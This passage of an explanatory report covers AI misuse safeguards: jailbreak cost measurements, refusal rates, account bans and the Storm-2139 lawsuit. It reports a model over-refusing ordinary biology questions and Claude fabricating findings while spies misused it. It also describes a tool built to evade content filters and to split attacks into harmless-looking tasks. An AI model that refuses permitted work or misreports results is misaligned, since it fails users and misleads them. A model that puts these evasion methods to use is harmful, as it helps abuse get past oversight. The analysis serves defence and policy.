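The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's 87% drop is from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs directly in their table, the rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the progress on wrong refusals therefore came before the new architecture, probably from better training of the older classifiers. Users still benefit from the full drop, from 3,800 wrong refusals in a million to 500.

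### Measuring safeguards in hours

Anthropic ran or paid for most of these tests. Independent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that companies allow to attack their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts broke the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

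The fortyfold increase in six months comes from only two systems, which the Institute picked as an example of progress. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and basic, widely available ones still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them.

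The same model can be well defended on one subject and poorly defended on another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A classifier trained on weapons rules does not protect a user in danger of self-harm or a woman whose photograph someone wants to alter. Companies have concentrated on weapons because the worst case is so bad, and perhaps because relatively few people have an innocent reason to ask about them.

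The hours an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards are a better measure of its safety than the company's assurance, but an imperfect one. Seven hours is less than a working day for a professional, but a long time for a novice, who might never succeed. The Institute's testers may also have advantages that outsiders lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. This access helps testers find flaws, but it means an outsider could need longer than they did.

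Automation could make human hours a poor measure, since software can try thousands of variations unattended. Also, only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to spend that time. Others can copy it in minutes until the company patches the weakness, which it can't do for open-weight models already on people's computers. The Institute takes these limits into account in its case for safeguards, arguing that strong defences on the most capable models can give society time to prepare before weaker or unguarded models catch up.

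### Results for 2026 models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, published in July, it broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used software to recombine the parts into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

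It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each. For Grok, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested. Grok's result isn't surprising, since reporters had already got it to undress people in photographs without disguising their requests.

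An attacker can choose the weakest model, so the $58 price matters more to public safety than the $14,000 one unless the stronger models also know much more. Both prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. It warns that its failure to break a model doesn't certify that model as secure. The ranking is still useful because all four models faced the same attacks, whereas companies usually compare a new model only with their own previous one.

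Other tests in 2026 also found gaps. Cisco researchers asked chatbots about biological weapons and got past the safeguards of every one they tried, succeeding up to 88% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The UK Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every prohibited hacking request OpenAI had supplied (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

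In OpenAI's own tests, its newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who can keep trying would still have good odds, since 8.5% of requests got through. These figures concern hacking, so they may not carry over to weapons.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41% of OpenAI's tests and none of FAR.AI's. This is probably because OpenAI measured the model's trained refusals, the layer it says it improved for Astra, while FAR.AI attacked the whole product with its classifiers on. The two also used different attacks. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were running.

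Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks instead of counting only universal ones. Its draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and so far covers only hacking. Anthropic would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A similar scale for weapons would answer much of Willison's objection, because it would score partial jailbreaks too.

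### Blocking nearly all of biology

Claude Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's test, but the protection made it less useful to its users. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

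The system sends a blocked question to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing outright. That model can answer most everyday questions well enough. This is sensible because the classifier is often wrong, and a student whose question about cell division is blocked still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

Refusals affect professional scientists more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when a less capable model could answer the questions it refused. The score fell to 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. At least 37% of the questions had therefore set off a safeguard. The overall score across all of Vals AI's tests barely changed (75.1% to 74.9%), so the average alone would have hidden the problem almost completely.

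In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. The classifier still blocked requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

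Better rules can't fully solve this, because some good research looks just like preparing a weapon. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give verified researchers wider access, which would replace some of the guessing about intent with a check on who is asking.

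Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Narrowing the margin reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through, unless the classifier also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company says the new classifier is better and still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. It published the 85% drop in fallbacks without saying how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the change, so outsiders can see how biologists benefited but can't tell whether protection weakened.

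## Account bans, identity checks and lawsuits over AI bypass tools

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can block an answer, but it can't stop the user from trying again a minute later. Monitoring an account over days or weeks lets a company link requests that look harmless on their own, impose a penalty and limit how many tries a user gets. However, people can get around these controls by opening new accounts or stealing someone else's.

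### From flags to a ban

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access to AI models, describes this kind of monitoring on Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's business customers. Classifiers label requests and answers by type of harm and severity. Other software checks how often an account produces harmful content and how severe it is. Microsoft employees may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the labels. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can end the customer's access.

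Reviewing accounts only after several flags protects most honest users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its 2026 classifiers, and a company reviews any account with five flags in a month. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests a month would average half a flag. If the errors are independent, that person has about a 0.02% chance of reaching five flags in a month. Someone making prohibited requests, 90% of which the classifier catches, would typically reach five flags after about six requests.

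The errors aren't spread evenly across users, though. If the classifier wrongly flags 2.5% of chemistry questions, a teacher who asks 200 of them a month averages five flags and has a 56% chance of a review. An automatic ban at five flags would be a bad rule because a reviewer who reads the conversations should recognise lesson planning.

Account limits are also weaker when new accounts are easy to open. A user with a 5% chance of getting a jailbreak through before the company closes each account will need about 20 accounts on average. Opening that many is easy if each requires only an email address, and much harder if each requires a verified identity. A Tesla driver who gets a strikeout can't get round it by opening another account.

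### Stolen keys and a resold tool

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who copies the key can pose as that customer. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft blames a network it calls Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says members collected credentials that customers had exposed in public sources, though the company says in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how they got all the keys.

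The complaint alleges that the group built a simple program for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL·E, and a relay server that forwarded each request to Microsoft with a stolen key. The program was designed to stop Azure from rewriting requests to make them safer. It also reported which requests the filter had rejected, which helped the group learn how to get past the filter. The system could remove the hidden label that identified a picture as AI-generated. The defendants allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

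Microsoft says three of the tool's users it identified gained access without permission but don't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. They may have wanted free access, since the companies whose keys they used were paying for it.

A stolen key also puts the abuse on the wrong customer's record, so banning the account would punish the victim. But a sudden run of sexual images from an ordinary business is a good sign that someone has stolen its key. Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and says their use would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024.

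### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the defendants relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

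On 27 February, Microsoft named four people it described as developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam (Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025)). It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors. No court is known to have ruled on Microsoft's allegations.

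NHTSA ordered the makers of the Autopilot Buddy to stop, but Microsoft is a private company and couldn't do that to the group, so it sued under laws on computer fraud, racketeering, trademarks and copyright. The copyright claims are the most unusual. US law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and Microsoft argues that its Azure software, including the content filters, is such a work. On each of two counts, it claims $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per count. That is far more than California's fines for defeat devices in cars, but Microsoft may find it hard to collect damages from defendants in Iran or Vietnam.

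If a court accepted that getting round a content filter breaks a digital lock, researchers who test safeguards without permission might also be at legal risk. But the stolen keys make this case easier for Microsoft to win, so a victory might settle little about people who jailbreak a chatbot from their own accounts.

There is no known final judgment, settlement or arrest in the Storm-2139 case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions only the court-ordered seizure for this case. It also reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included any such outcome here.

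### Spies who posed as security testers

Monitoring over time matters most when each request has a plausible innocent purpose. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

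The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

The individual requests concealed the attack, but Anthropic eventually detected it from the pattern of sustained activity. By then, the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, but did not say how long the campaign had been running. At even two requests a second, an attacker can make 7,200 in an hour, so a review that takes a day is far too slow. Anthropic later said it was developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

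Even with a faster alarm, attackers would be hard to tell apart from honest security testers, who also scan networks and look for weaknesses. Testers have the target's permission, but the traffic doesn't show this.

### How companies link accounts

OpenAI's reports describe some of the clues that link accounts to each other or to a known group. In one case from 2025, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages (OpenAI's *Cyber Operation*, 2025). In another, the account holders posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, and OpenAI (2025) concluded that one operator was managing several of the accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose users asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden.

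Other companies may see signs of misuse that the AI company can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely stay on one platform and may use several AI models. Sharing signals between companies is therefore useful, because a ban from one service may only send the user to another.

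Stolen keys are also a problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole a target's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account monitoring may have eventually stopped them, but three weeks is a long time for criminals who, in another attack, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

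### What the ban figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure covers any breach of its rules, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure how many people tried to get past a safeguard. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking over the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

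OpenAI counts networks, each of which may contain many accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The two companies' totals can't be compared. Neither shows whether misuse is rising, because a company that improves its detection will also report more bans.

All these figures omit anyone who went undetected. Anthropic says its 2026 case studies are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. It found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may explain this, but skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding detection.

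OpenAI could use tips from outsiders to estimate roughly what share of abusive accounts its own software catches. If other companies reported 50 abusive accounts and the software had already flagged 10 of them, it would seem to catch about 20%. That estimate would be too high if outsiders mostly notice careless users, whom OpenAI would also find easily. Even so, readers would learn more about detection from a published estimate like this than from a total number of bans.

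### Wrongful bans and privacy

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. Overturned bans made up 0.4% of all bans, which probably understates the error rate, since some people with good grounds won't have appealed and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected others. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.2 million, but that is probably too high because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

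A wrongful ban can do far more damage than a wrongful refusal. The user may lose old conversations or a tool that their work depends on, and a business customer may lose the service its product is built on. Microsoft usually warns Azure customers and gives them a chance to explain, which seems a sensible model for cases that aren't severe. But an attacker can learn from a warning which accounts the company has noticed, so it makes sense to skip warnings in cases like the espionage campaign.

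Monitoring users over time also requires keeping what they write. Azure normally stores requests and answers for up to 30 days, and employees can open them only after the software has flagged them. Storing them longer would help reviewers connect requests that an attacker spreads over months, but a thief or a government could then take more data. Identity checks add another sensitive record. Age checks have already exposed some users' documents to theft, which is a good reason to ask for identification only when people want access to dangerous capabilities.

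### Wider access for verified professionals

If a chatbot helps anyone who claims to be a security tester, attackers will make the same claim, but if it refuses everyone, real testers can't use it. A verified access programme doesn't rely on what users claim in a conversation. The company checks who a customer is and what the work involves, then relaxes some of the safeguards for that account.

Microsoft gives full control over Azure's content filters only to business customers it has approved. Customers who handle confidential or regulated data can also apply to change the abuse monitoring, if they meet extra criteria and attest to specific uses. If Microsoft lets them turn the monitoring off, Microsoft stores none of their requests or answers. This protects a hospital's records, for example, but removes the evidence that reviewers would need to catch a customer who had lied.

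The same approach could serve cybersecurity, where a company might check an applicant's employer and professional record. An unverified user would then gain little by claiming to be a tester in a chat, because the model could refer them to the application. Lying on the application would become more attractive, however. If an applicant has a probability q of passing the check, gains V from the wider access and pays a cost C to build a false identity, lying is worthwhile when

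qV > C

A stricter check lowers q and raises C. But tightening the safeguards for everyone else raises V, so the check has to improve as the safeguards do. Even for an honest application, C may be too high for a student or hobbyist, while an intelligence service can afford a front company. Someone who can steal a verified customer's key doesn't need to apply.

Professional credentials are also an imperfect guide to intent. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. A check of the attacker's record as a researcher might have counted those rewards in their favour. For the riskiest work, an AI company could also ask for proof that the owner of the target system had agreed to the test. Verified accounts still need monitoring, because a check covers only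 what was true on the day it was done.

### Whether bans deter anyone

A ban can stop abuse without deterring the abuser, who may return under another name. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a likely Russian influence operation had returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. One case doesn't show how often banned users return, and a threat report wouldn't include people who gave up after a ban. AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many banned users they later catch with new accounts.

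Microsoft says its lawsuit had a powerful deterrent effect on Storm-2139. After the filings became public, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. The group was clearly rattled, but its members may not have stopped, and their customers may have found another supplier.

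Courts can also directly forbid people from using AI. In June 2026, a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime group from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). People willing to commit fraud from abroad are unlikely to obey such an order.

The best figures come from a case about ordinary Microsoft accounts. A Vietnam-based group called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent accounts to sell to other criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. The drop came from cutting off the supply of accounts instead of banning them one at a time. But the group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024.
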